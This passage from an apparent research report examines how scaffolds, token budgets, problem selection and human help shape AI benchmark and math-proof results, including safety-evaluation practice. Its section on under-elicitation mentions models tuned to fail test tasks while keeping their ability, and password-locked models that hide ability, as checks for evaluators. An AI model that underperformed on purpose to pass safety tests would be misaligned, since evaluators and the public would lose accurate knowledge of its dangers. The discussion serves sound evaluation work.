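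The 40-fold figure probably exaggerates the difference in cost. Vats and Golev report that Goose used fewer than 800 tokens per turn with one of the models, which is implausibly few if each turn resends the conversation so far. They list token accounting as one possible cause of the difference. Liu and Han calculated costs from the developers' price lists and found much smaller differences, ranging from under 10% with some models to three- or fourfold with another. The cheapest scaffold also changed from model to model. In one case mini-SWE-agent, which sends the shortest instructions, used the most tokens because the model took more steps.

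The studies also give mixed evidence on whether better models depend less on the scaffold. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less across scaffolds. Starace predicted the same pattern on GAIA but found it only on the easier questions. On the harder ones, the strongest of the three Anthropic models had the largest gap. A strong model may need less help with tasks it can nearly do alone but still gain a lot from the scaffold on tasks slightly too hard for it to do alone.

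For proofs, Yang and colleagues' TCSAlgBench comes closest to a full grid of models and scaffolds, testing models in single calls and in a revision loop. One run of the loop added 13 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's single-call score but only 1.5 to Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 was a point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in single calls and nine points behind it in the loop. The scaffold's benefit therefore depends on the model for proofs, as it does for software. The effect is large relative to the scores, since the loop more than tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's.

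One reason for the difference in size is that Yang and colleagues compared a model with a feedback loop to one without, while the coding studies mostly compare one complete agent with another. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all let the model run its code, read the errors and try again, so swapping one for another keeps that loop, which is the most valuable part of the scaffold. Their similar scores don't show that a mathematician can do without a verifier.

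### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The most publicized scaffold effect of 2026 involved what the model carries forward between requests, not a critic or repeated attempts. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals an AI system has to work out by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% in one with an adapter for OpenAI's models. In the standard scaffold, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

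Greater spending can't explain the improvement, because the run with the adapter cost $18,817 and the standard run cost $26,098 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The adapter run also used a lower reasoning setting, high rather than maximum (EconoTimes, 2026).

An earlier model shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of cutting it off. Together, the four scores form a rough two-by-two grid:

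| | Standard | Reasoning kept | Scaffold effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 | +30.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | +37.2 |

If we average over the two orders in which the model and scaffold can be changed, the model accounts for about 58 of the 92 points between the lowest and highest scores, and the scaffold for about 34. These shares are approximate because OpenAI ran one of the four tests itself and the setups weren't identical. They are still enough to reject The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, since the older model scored below 40% with a similar scaffold.

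Whether the adapter adds ability or removes a handicap depends on what counts as normal conditions for the model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that it removes a handicap. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they act, and keeps that reasoning in the conversation in training and in its products. The official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest parts of the history, so the model had to keep redoing reasoning under conditions it hadn't met in training.

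The scaffold arguably adds ability, because a language model retains nothing between requests and any memory has to come from software. But GPT-6 Astra could also write notes in the standard scaffold, so part of the 37-point gap may come from its poor choices about what to write down, which is a weakness of the model.

OpenAI's description seems closer to the truth. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and no outside judgment. It gives the model back what it had already worked out. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, made a similar distinction in response to the GPT-5.6 Sol result. According to The Decoder, he rules out scaffolds built to solve the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, even if they differ between companies, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. That rule is sensible for measuring what customers can get from a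 model, but a ranking of companies' models under it wouldn't show how much of a lead comes from a better memory system.

A proof scaffold that passes on only the latest draft and a list of faults may handicap its prover in the same way. Hiding the earlier reasoning from the verifier makes sense. Hiding it from the prover might prevent the prover from getting stuck on old ideas, but the case for this is less certain. A scaffold that keeps the hidden reasoning for the prover and withholds it from the verifier would be worth testing.

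### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of ten points means different things on different tests. Compute-equivalent gain is an attempt at a common unit. It states a scaffold's benefit as the extra training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, that would have raised the plain model's score by the same amount. If f(C) is the plain score of a model trained with compute C, and the scaffold raises that score to f_s(C), the gain is the factor g for which

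f(gC) = f_s(C)

Suppose the new model in the invented grid took ten times as much training compute as the old one, and plain scores rise by the same number of points with each tenfold increase. The plain score rose from 30 to 55, so each tenfold increase adds 25 points. The scaffold's 20-point gain for the old model is then equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(20/25), or about 6.3. Its 10-point gain for the new model is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 2.5, provided the trend continues beyond the new model.

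This unit helps forecasters judge whether a new scaffold is a minor improvement or equivalent to a new generation of models. It also lets them compare a scaffold with other ways to improve a system, such as fine-tuning.

However, the result is very sensitive to the curve f, which is rarely known. Successive models differ in their data and training methods as well as in compute. If better data accounted for half of the new model's 25 points, a factor of ten in compute would add only 12.5 points, and the scaffold's gain for the old model would rise from 6.3 to about 40. The result is also sensitive to errors in the score. If the scaffold effect is uncertain by five points either way, the 6.3 could be anything from 4 to 10.

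Sometimes a scaffold's benefit can't be expressed as a multiple of training compute. If models without a scaffold level off at 90% on some test, no amount of compute will match a scaffold that gets 95%. A scaffold with web search can find a lemma in a paper that appeared after training ended, and training a larger model on the same data would not supply that lemma. When a scaffold combines models from several companies, as ProofCouncil does, it isn't clear whose training compute to multiply.

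Compute-equivalent gain also leaves out the cost of running the scaffold. A developer pays for training once, but users pay for the scaffold on every problem. A scaffold as expensive as ProofCouncil may cost much less than training a larger model if the aim is to prove ten lemmas, but much more if the aim is to prove ten million. The gain is therefore hard to interpret without the running cost, and it applies only to the test and models on which it was measured.

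### Whether a model has a capability of its own

All these methods assume that part of a score belongs to the model. A skeptic can object that no such part exists, because even a plain call has a scaffold of sorts. Someone chose the prompt, the reasoning setting, the length limit and, in First Proof's October test, access to web search, and without a prompt there is nothing to grade. On this view, only a model and scaffold together have capabilities, and a score can't be divided between them any more than a rectangle's area can be divided between its width and height.

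The objection is right that no experiment will ever isolate a score for the bare model, and that "plain" is a label for one particular choice of settings. ARC Prize intended its standard scaffold to be neutral, but it suited some models' training much better than others'.

Zhang and colleagues reply that the objection is right about deployment, since a customer uses the model and scaffold together and needs only their combined score. People who compare models still need to know how the score changes when they replace the model and keep everything else the same. That change is well defined even without a score for the bare model. In the invented grid, the new model scores 25 points higher without the scaffold and 15 points higher with it, and both figures are facts about the models. Similarly, doubling the rectangle's width doubles its area, even though the area can't be divided between its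 sides.

A stronger version of the reply defines capability relative to a stated set of scaffolds and a stated budget:

capability(M) = the highest S(M, scaffold, budget, problem set) over the scaffolds in the set

This definition reconciles the contradictory results on Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30 in PI, but a user would give each model a scaffold that suits it. Li and colleagues tested each model in five scaffolds, including its developer's own. Claude did best in OpenHands, solving 36 of 63 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did best in PI, solving 38. By this definition, the two models are about equally capable on these tasks.

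The definition has drawbacks. Picking the highest of several noisy scores favors lucky runs, so the chosen scaffold needs to be tested again on new problems. The score can also rise whenever someone invents a better scaffold, so any measured capability is only a lower bound. Someone also has to decide which scaffolds the set may include. A scaffold that gets the key idea from another company's model, or has the proof of a similar lemma built into its prompt, would raise the score without showing anything about M. Lean and computer algebra are harder to classify. They supply checks and calculations that the model might not manage alone, but mathematicians use them too and still get credit for the resulting theorems.

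## Problem choice, human help and unreported failures

A published AI proof is usually the work of people as well as a model and a scaffold. People choose the problem, word it, steer the run, pick the best output, repair the write-up and decide whether to publish. Each of these steps can make the model look more successful without changing the model.

### How people change the apparent success rate

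The choice of problems can have the largest effect on the success rate. Epoch AI, a research organization that tests AI models, ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on two collections of open problems and required a Lean proof or disproof for each problem. On 100 conjectures about integer sequences from *OEIS Open*, with a budget of up to $200 per problem, Fable 5 resolved 44 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 43. On the 68 problems of *FrontierMath Erdős*, with up to $300 per problem, neither model resolved any. The gap comes mainly from the choice of problems. The scaffold for the Erdős problems had some extra features, but those had made no difference when Epoch AI tried them with other models on the integer sequences.

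When a model proves a lemma, people have usually also come up with the statement it proves. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that, in his own work, finding the statement is often much harder than proving it.

The wording can also make a problem easier. One conjecture in *OEIS Open* is that a sequence matches, after a shift, another sequence shown in a figure elsewhere. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, which made the claim trivially true. A model proved this version for $3, and the conjecture counted as solved.

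In Hasan, Jain and Samin's olympiad tests, steering GPT-5.5 with a 25-word strategy was enough for it to complete nearly every proof.

An expert who picks the best output is very good at filtering out failed proofs. If a model has a 25% chance of proving each of ten lemmas on any one attempt, choosing the best of three attempts at each lemma raises the average number of correct proofs from 2.5 to 5.8.

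Expert repairs can turn a failure into a pass. If an expert had fixed ProofCouncil's write-up of problem 10 before the June submission, the problem might well have counted as solved.

### OpenAI's February submissions to First Proof

OpenAI's work on First Proof's first batch involved most of these kinds of help. The rules barred human mathematical input, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that staff ran several versions of an internal model while it was still being trained, and sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. After experts commented on some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also passed material between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. For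 some problems, which the announcement doesn't list, they used their own judgment to choose the best of a few attempts to submit.

Scaffolds automate much of the help that people gave OpenAI's system. Suggesting an earlier strategy serves the same purpose as a notes file, expert feedback serves the same purpose as a critic, and choosing among attempts is a filter. Mathematicians were therefore part of the system's scaffold, and they were probably better critics than any model available in February.

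OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Six days after releasing the proofs, OpenAI withdrew its claim about problem 2, citing First Proof's official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. That left at least five proofs likely to be correct, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

Problems 9 and 10 are weak evidence of an advance by the new model, because public models had also solved them in the organizers' own trials. A proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 also already existed. The evidence of an advance therefore rests mainly on problems 4, 5 and 6. James Lee, the OpenAI researcher who ran the model, says it solved 9 and 10 early on and at least three more as training continued. Better training may explain those three, but the extra attempts and suggestions from staff could also have contributed.

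Nobody can now separate these effects. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the researchers didn't keep clear records of their transcripts. OpenAI later published a prompting method meant to give similar results without human intervention, but had tested it on only one of the proofs. OpenAI's Pachocki called the work a "chaotic sprint" and acknowledged that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

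### Ten published results, out of an unknown number

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, had produced new results on ten open problems. They include a construction of a non-sofic group, a group that finite sets of permutations can't approximate in a certain sense. Mathematicians had not known whether any such group existed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls the ten a selection and says the tokens needed to find all the solutions cost roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which also formalized each argument in Lean.

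The figure of $200 per result is correct but incomplete. It uses GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, and GPT-6 Astra turned out to cost about twice as much per token, so the same tokens would cost about $4,000 at Astra's prices. The figure also appears to exclude the work on the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. Most importantly, it excludes the problems that Astra failed to solve. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of failures, but OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success and hadn't spent much on each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*.

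Ten solutions could have come from 12 problems or from 500. If each failure cost as much as a success, the difference would look like this:

| Problems tried | Success rate | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 83% | $240 |
| 50 | 20% | $1,000 |
| 500 | 2% | $10,000 |

Epoch AI's records for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra show how large the gap can be. Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the main run of *FrontierMath Erdős*, and three more when Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and varied scaffolds. The cheapest successful runs on these five problems cost $47, $154, $363, $405 and $617, or about $1,600 in total. A company that published only these runs could truthfully say that its model had solved five important Erdős problems for about $320 each. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 per solved problem, about 140 times as much.

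OpenAI's ratio could be much smaller. Epoch AI chose its problems in advance for their difficulty, counted only solutions in Lean, and gave the model no internet access. It also went back to most of the unsolved problems and made 172 attempts on 56 of them but solved none, whereas Brown says that OpenAI spent little on each problem.

The ten results show that Astra could find proofs at this level and that the successful searches were cheap. It also doesn't matter whether people picked the best of several outputs, because a wrong proof would not have received a Lean certificate. But the results don't show how often Astra succeeds on such problems, what a solution costs once failures are included, or how far Astra was ahead of other models.

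The last of these is uncertain partly because other models may never have tried the same problems. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, passes on a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 have since proved in ordinary chats that non-sofic groups exist. If so, some of the credit for that result belongs to whoever thought of asking. But the later models had an advantage because people already knew that such a group existed and that a model could find one, so they knew which way to direct the search and that it was worth continuing.

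The same uncertainty affects most announcements of this kind. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quoted Terence Tao describing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about how they were obtained. OpenAI's October release left less uncertainty because readers could also learn roughly how many problems the company had tried.

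### Studies that count the failures

Two studies set out to report the missing counts of how many problems were attempted, and both fixed their lists of problems before running any model. *OEIS Open* reuses all 492 conjectures on which Google DeepMind had tested AlphaProof Nexus. DeepMind had started with 2,649 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and asked Gemini to select 500 that were interesting but not famous and looked suitable for automated proof. Eight were dropped for technical reasons. The resulting set isn't a random sample of open conjectures.

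The scaffold in *OEIS Open* is a simple loop in which the model can run commands, edit files and check its remaining budget. The model has Lean and computer algebra but no internet. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a $50 limit. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. On the random subset of 100 conjectures, with a $200 limit, the five models tested scored between 29% and 44%.

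The reported average of $10 per conjecture for Opus 4.8 covers only the runs that succeeded. Failed runs typically ended when they reached the spending limit. If all 345 did, they cost $17,250, compared with $1,470 for the successful runs. The full cost would then be about $127 per resolved conjecture, nearly 13 times the reported average.

Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no links or references, and one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the set. A 30% success rate here doesn't suggest a similar rate on conjectures that specialists have worked on for years.

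Jenne and colleagues came closer to a random sample of current mathematics. They collected conjectures from recent preprints and used language models to remove those that weren't open, which left 1,924. They then drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures wouldn't dominate.

Their scaffold is minimal. GPT-5.6 Sol received the conjecture, the full paper, access to web search and a single prompt requesting a proof, a counterexample or a report that it had found neither. Unresolved conjectures went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and then to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The median cost per conjecture was $0.97 in the first pass, $0.41 in the second and $1.71 in the third.

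The three passes produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A new instance of the same model checked each one and accepted 84%, or about 105. At the median prices, the passes cost about $400 in total, or roughly $4 per accepted result.

That is cheap, but no experts checked the results and the checker could share the solver's mistakes, so 105 out of 200 can't be treated as a success rate. If only 31.5% of the accepted results were correct, as with Aletheia's on the Erdős problems, the true rate would be about 17%. The newer models are probably more reliable than that, but we can't tell from the study how much more.

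Many of the correct results may also leave the intended conjecture unresolved. The reviewing models classed about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two passes as ones that a specialist would routinely try. One proposed counterexample was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with one vertex. Whoever posed those conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases. Conjectures in papers often depend on assumptions stated elsewhere or not at all, so a model can refute the written version without refuting the intended one.

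The following table compares these results with those of *FrontierMath Erdős*. The costs include failures, and for the two Lean benchmarks they are calculated on the assumption that failed runs used the whole budget.

| Study | Problems | How they were chosen | Limit per problem | Best result | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenne and colleagues | 200 | Random sample from recent papers | None | 52.5% accepted by a model | About $4 |
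| *OEIS Open*, full set | 492 | Selected by Gemini | $50 | 30% | About $127 |
| *OEIS Open*, subset | 100 | Random subset of the 492 | $200 | 44% | Over $250 |
| *FrontierMath Erdős* | 68 | Selected by Thomas Bloom for interest and difficulty | $300 | 3% | About $10,000 |

The cost per result varies by a factor of about 2,500. Part of this variation comes from requiring a Lean proof and using different models, but much of it must come from differences between the problems. A success rate or cost for "open problems" therefore means little without a description of how the problems were chosen.

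### Solutions that were already in the literature

In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems," according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation." GPT-5 had found existing papers containing the solutions. The Decoder reports that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

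The list contained errors before GPT-5. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of them had been solved years earlier. A model searching the web for solutions to problems on such a list will find old solutions along with any new ones, and counting them together overstates how many proofs the model discovered.

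A community wiki now tries to separate the two. *From Solvers to Research* summarizes the wiki's records of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. In about half, people made a significant contribution. In about a quarter, people did not, but comparable results existed in the literature, whether known beforehand or found later. The remaining quarter are the work of AI alone with no comparable literature identified, and that share could shrink as people find more old papers.

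Credit is harder to assign when the theorem is new but the key idea is not. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't identify where the ideas came from. Two of Astra's ten results relied on ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, according to experts interviewed for Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The proof about sphere packing used an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. The key step in the construction of a non-sofic group combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI originally said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, but later revised that wording.

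Abouzaid and colleagues say that it is hard to separate a model's ability to solve problems from its ability to search. First Proof uses unpublished work, so systems can look for useful theorems, as a mathematician would, but shouldn't be able to find the finished proof. This precaution isn't perfect, since a proof for problem 9 already existed. For problem 1, a sketch of a proof was in an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, who contributed the problem, but the public models that the organizers tried still couldn't fill in the gaps.

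### Whether search and human help should count

None of this help is improper in itself. Mathematicians choose problems they have some hope of solving, search the literature, ask colleagues for advice and discard failed attempts, and no journal asks how many other problems they tried. Someone who needs a lemma can reasonably do all of this with a model. At the time of the GPT-5 episode, Tao considered literature search among the most immediately useful things AI could do for mathematics. Search and selection mislead only when someone presents the result as the model's unaided work.

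This is right when the claim is about mathematics, because whether non-sofic groups exist doesn't depend on how many other problems OpenAI tried. It also explains what went wrong in October 2025. Finding solutions to ten problems listed as open was useful, and Sellke described them accurately, but calling the problems "previously unsolved" caused the trouble.

OpenAI stated that Astra generated the mathematical arguments and that people helped with the manuscripts and Lean proofs. Even if that is a complete account of who did what, it doesn't include a success rate, so a mathematician with a similar problem can't tell whether Astra has an 80% chance of solving it or a 2% chance. Anyone deciding whether to pay for a run also needs to know about the failures.

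A mathematician working in their own field can suggest strategies, notice a gap and ask for a clearer argument, much as OpenAI's staff and experts did in February. The success rate with that kind of help may be a better guide to what the mathematician can expect than the unaided rate. Measuring it would require a record of every hint and correction, and of the hours the experts spent.

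## Choosing the scaffold for a capability test

The right scaffold for a capability test depends on whether the tester wants to compare models, predict the results ordinary users will get, or show that a model can't do something dangerous. Similarly, a test that lets a mathematician steer the model and a test that forbids it can both be sound, because they measure different things.

Models should be compared in the same scaffold and with the same budget, so that only the model changes. It's safer to repeat the comparison in a second scaffold, since the first may suit one of the models better, as PI suited GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), recommend comparing model generations over a wide range of budgets, because newer models often outperform older ones only at larger budgets.

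A test meant to predict ordinary use should use the scaffold that users have. For many mathematicians that is an AI company's own app, with perhaps two or three retries, so ProofCouncil's score at nearly $190 per problem would be a poor guide. The budget should be realistic too. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a measure proposed by the security company Irregular, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the token limit is so low that almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. Someone paying for proofs would want a limit that keeps it close to its lowest point.

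To rule out a dangerous ability, a test needs the strongest scaffold a determined user could build, because a failure shows only that the model didn't manage the task in that scaffold at that budget. A success in any scaffold shows that the model can do the task with that much help. How strong the scaffold has to be depends on the user. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* considers an attacker's skill at getting good work out of a model, knowledge of the subject, and access to computing power.

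### Under-elicitation

Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that leaves some of its ability unused. The best-known measurement is in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which tested an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of human-checked software issues. The model solved about 33% of the issues with the paper's simple scaffold, which gave it a command line, Python and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

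The two scaffolds differed in many ways, so we can't tell from the 29-point gap which feature helped. Pimpale and colleagues note that top scaffolds usually use more computing power and often include prompts written for that benchmark, which may be useless elsewhere. But anyone who relied on the 33% result would have underestimated by nearly half what a skilled user could get from the model.

A test that gives a model too few tokens can miss that the model has passed a safety threshold. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards once a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. A test with 2 million tokens would put this model far below the threshold, and one with 50 million would put it above.

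AISI's measurements suggest that such cases are realistic. In one of its cyber tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model with a limit below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. A test with such a limit would have recorded every model as failing to complete the attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also points out that attackers don't need any skill to raise a token limit.

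The reason a run failed also matters. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first, so AISI didn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Likewise, a Lean timeout is weak evidence that a model can't prove a lemma.

### Allowing for better scaffolds later

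A company can't recall a model's weights after someone has published or stolen them, and people may keep building better scaffolds for that model for years. A safety test therefore has to estimate what the model could do with scaffolds that don't exist yet.

In the procedure METR (2024) proposed, evaluators develop the scaffold on one set of tasks and measure the score on another. They then read the failed runs and sort the failures by how easy they would be to fix. Some have nothing to do with ability, such as a prompt that cuts off the instructions or a model that stops with most of its budget left. Evaluators repair these even on the final test, or count the runs as successes. Other failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators try to reduce these during development but leave any that remain in the final score. For an intermediate group,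 a fix would help on one kind of task and hurt on another, as when a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

Suppose a system proves 40 of 100 lemmas, loses 10 runs to crashes and truncated prompts, and gets the other 50 wrong. The procedure allows the 10 lost runs to be counted as successes, for a score of 50. That is probably too high, since some of those runs would have failed anyway. Overestimating is safer when the aim is to rule out a danger, but a mathematician choosing a system would do better to use the score of 40 or rerun the 10.

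Evaluators then add a safety margin for later improvements. METR doesn't say how large the margin should be, but it suggests checking it afterwards by asking another team to beat the score and by comparing the projection with what later agents achieve. METR describes its advice as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way. AISI's protocol cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, which suggests the margin may need to be large.

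Developers have an incentive to under-elicit a model's abilities, because a low score lets them release it with fewer safeguards. METR warns that a developer could tune a model to fail the test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. Testers can check their procedure by trying it on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that seven of 12 companies' policies stated that the company intends to avoid underestimating a model's full capabilities. The seven were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. Stating this intention doesn't guarantee thorough tests, but some policies also explain how to interpret a low score. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the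 model's capabilities, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

OpenAI applied similar reasoning to Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it said that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model had reached the framework's "critical" level. This is a better standard than waiting for proof that a model has crossed a threshold, because an inconclusive test then leads to more caution. It still depends on good elicitation, since evaluators can wrongly rule out a capability if their scaffold is weak.

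### How long a scaffold's advantage lasts

The safety margin could shrink over time if models come to need scaffolds less. One argument that they will is that training teaches models to carry out the scaffold's loop themselves. Reasoning models already check their own drafts, and GPT-6 Astra did well on First Proof's October problems without a scaffold.

The opposing argument is that better models make better use of a scaffold. AISI reports that older models often stopped improving early in a long run because they lost track of their progress, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly. A model without those weaknesses can benefit from tools, notes and a large budget that an older model would have wasted.

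McFadyen and colleagues provide a good test of both arguments because they ran different models in the same scaffold, a ReAct loop. They tested three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The scaffold summarized earlier work whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers in one run.

The results for repeated submissions partly support the absorption argument. On Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, newer models tended to gain less from submitting again, mainly because they were right more often the first time. But there was no clear trend on FrontierMath or a set of difficult software issues, and newer models gained slightly more on medical questions. Each trend is based on only six models.

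The results for large budgets support the opposing argument. On FrontierMath, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by an average of 12 percentage points, and the two oldest models leveled off sooner than the newer ones. AISI found a similar pattern in cyber tasks. It estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about two hours to 14 hours for the best current models and widened the gap between newer and older models.

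Each argument therefore seems right about a different part of a scaffold. Instructions to check, reconsider or try again lose value as models learn to do these things unprompted. A large budget gains value, as does the software that makes a long run possible, such as the summaries in this experiment. METR has seen no major improvement from Claude Code or Codex in any of its tests since April 2025, so scaffolds tuned for one company's models haven't shown a lasting advantage.

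Information from outside the model should also remain useful. *ImProver 2* (2026) describes a scaffold for rewriting Lean proofs, for example to make them shorter. The scaffold shows the model Lean's open goals, relevant context and informal descriptions of the proof. This helped nearly all the models tested, large and small, and doubled one small DeepSeek model's average improvement in proof length. The models were all tested at about the same time, so the result doesn't show that the benefit will last. But a larger model will still need Lean to report the exact goal.

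None of these studies tested several generations of models both alone and with a critic like ProofCouncil's, so it is still unknown how long a critic will keep helping with research lemmas as models improve.

### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Testing every model at the largest plausible budget is expensive, so evaluators try to predict the result from cheaper runs. Such predictions are easiest to study for repeated independent attempts, where evaluators use 10 or 20 attempts per problem to estimate coverage after, say, 1,000.

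The most common way to forecast coverage is to plot it against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show that this can be very inaccurate. For example, a few very hard problems barely affect the early part of the curve but determine the shape of the later part. They instead assume that the problems' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, fit it to the number of successes on each problem, and calculate coverage from the fit. They also spend more of the sampling budget on the hardest problems. With 10,000 samples in total, their forecasts were much closer than those of earlier methods to the coverage measured with 10,000 samples per problem.

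However, no method can recover information that the samples don't contain. Consider two invented collections of lemmas. In collection A, half the lemmas have a success probability of 0.2 and the model can never prove the other half. In collection B, 80% have a probability of 0.05 and 20% have a probability of 0.3. With two attempts per lemma, they look identical:

| | Collection A | Collection B |
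|---|---|---|
| Both attempts succeed | 2% | 2% |
| Exactly one succeeds | 16% | 16% |
| Neither succeeds | 82% | 82% |
| Coverage after 100 attempts | 50% | 99.5% |

Testing a million lemmas twice each would not distinguish the collections, but a third attempt at each lemma would begin to. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove the general result that with n attempts per problem, the success counts determine coverage for up to n attempts but usually not for more, however many problems there are.

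They then measured the ambiguity in the data that Brown and colleagues released, using four combinations of model and benchmark. With sixteen attempts per problem, the failure rate after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and over 2,600 in the worst. In one case, a Beta forecast like that of Kazdan and colleagues underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. Such a forecast may still be the best available guess, but its accuracy depends on an assumption that can't be confirmed from the counts.

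Singh and Singh also give a bound that needs no such assumption. If a share u of the lemmas is still unproved after n attempts, the expected share after k attempts is between u^(k/n) and u. With 40% unproved after 16 attempts, the share after 64 would be between 2.6% (0.4⁴) and 40%. Accounting for sampling error would widen this range.

These methods don't apply to a loop that revises its proof, because the chance of success changes from one round to the next. For long runs, evaluators instead plot the score against the logarithm of the token budget. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points on its cyber tasks, which gives a straight line on this plot. Extending that line to larger budgets can predict too high a score. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that their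 gains eventually fell below a straight line. At that stage, starting new runs improved the results more than continuing the old ones.

To check whether a token budget is large enough, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit and convert the difference to a rate per tenfold increase in tokens. If a system proves 40% of a set of lemmas with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, the rate is 3 / log₁₀ 2, or about ten points. They call growth weak when the rate is below one point. A score that is still rising is best treated as a lower bound. Even a flat curve can be misleading if the remaining problems each need far more tokens than the limit allows. AISI is working on ways to forecast from runs with smaller budgets, but still lists whether this is possible as an open question.

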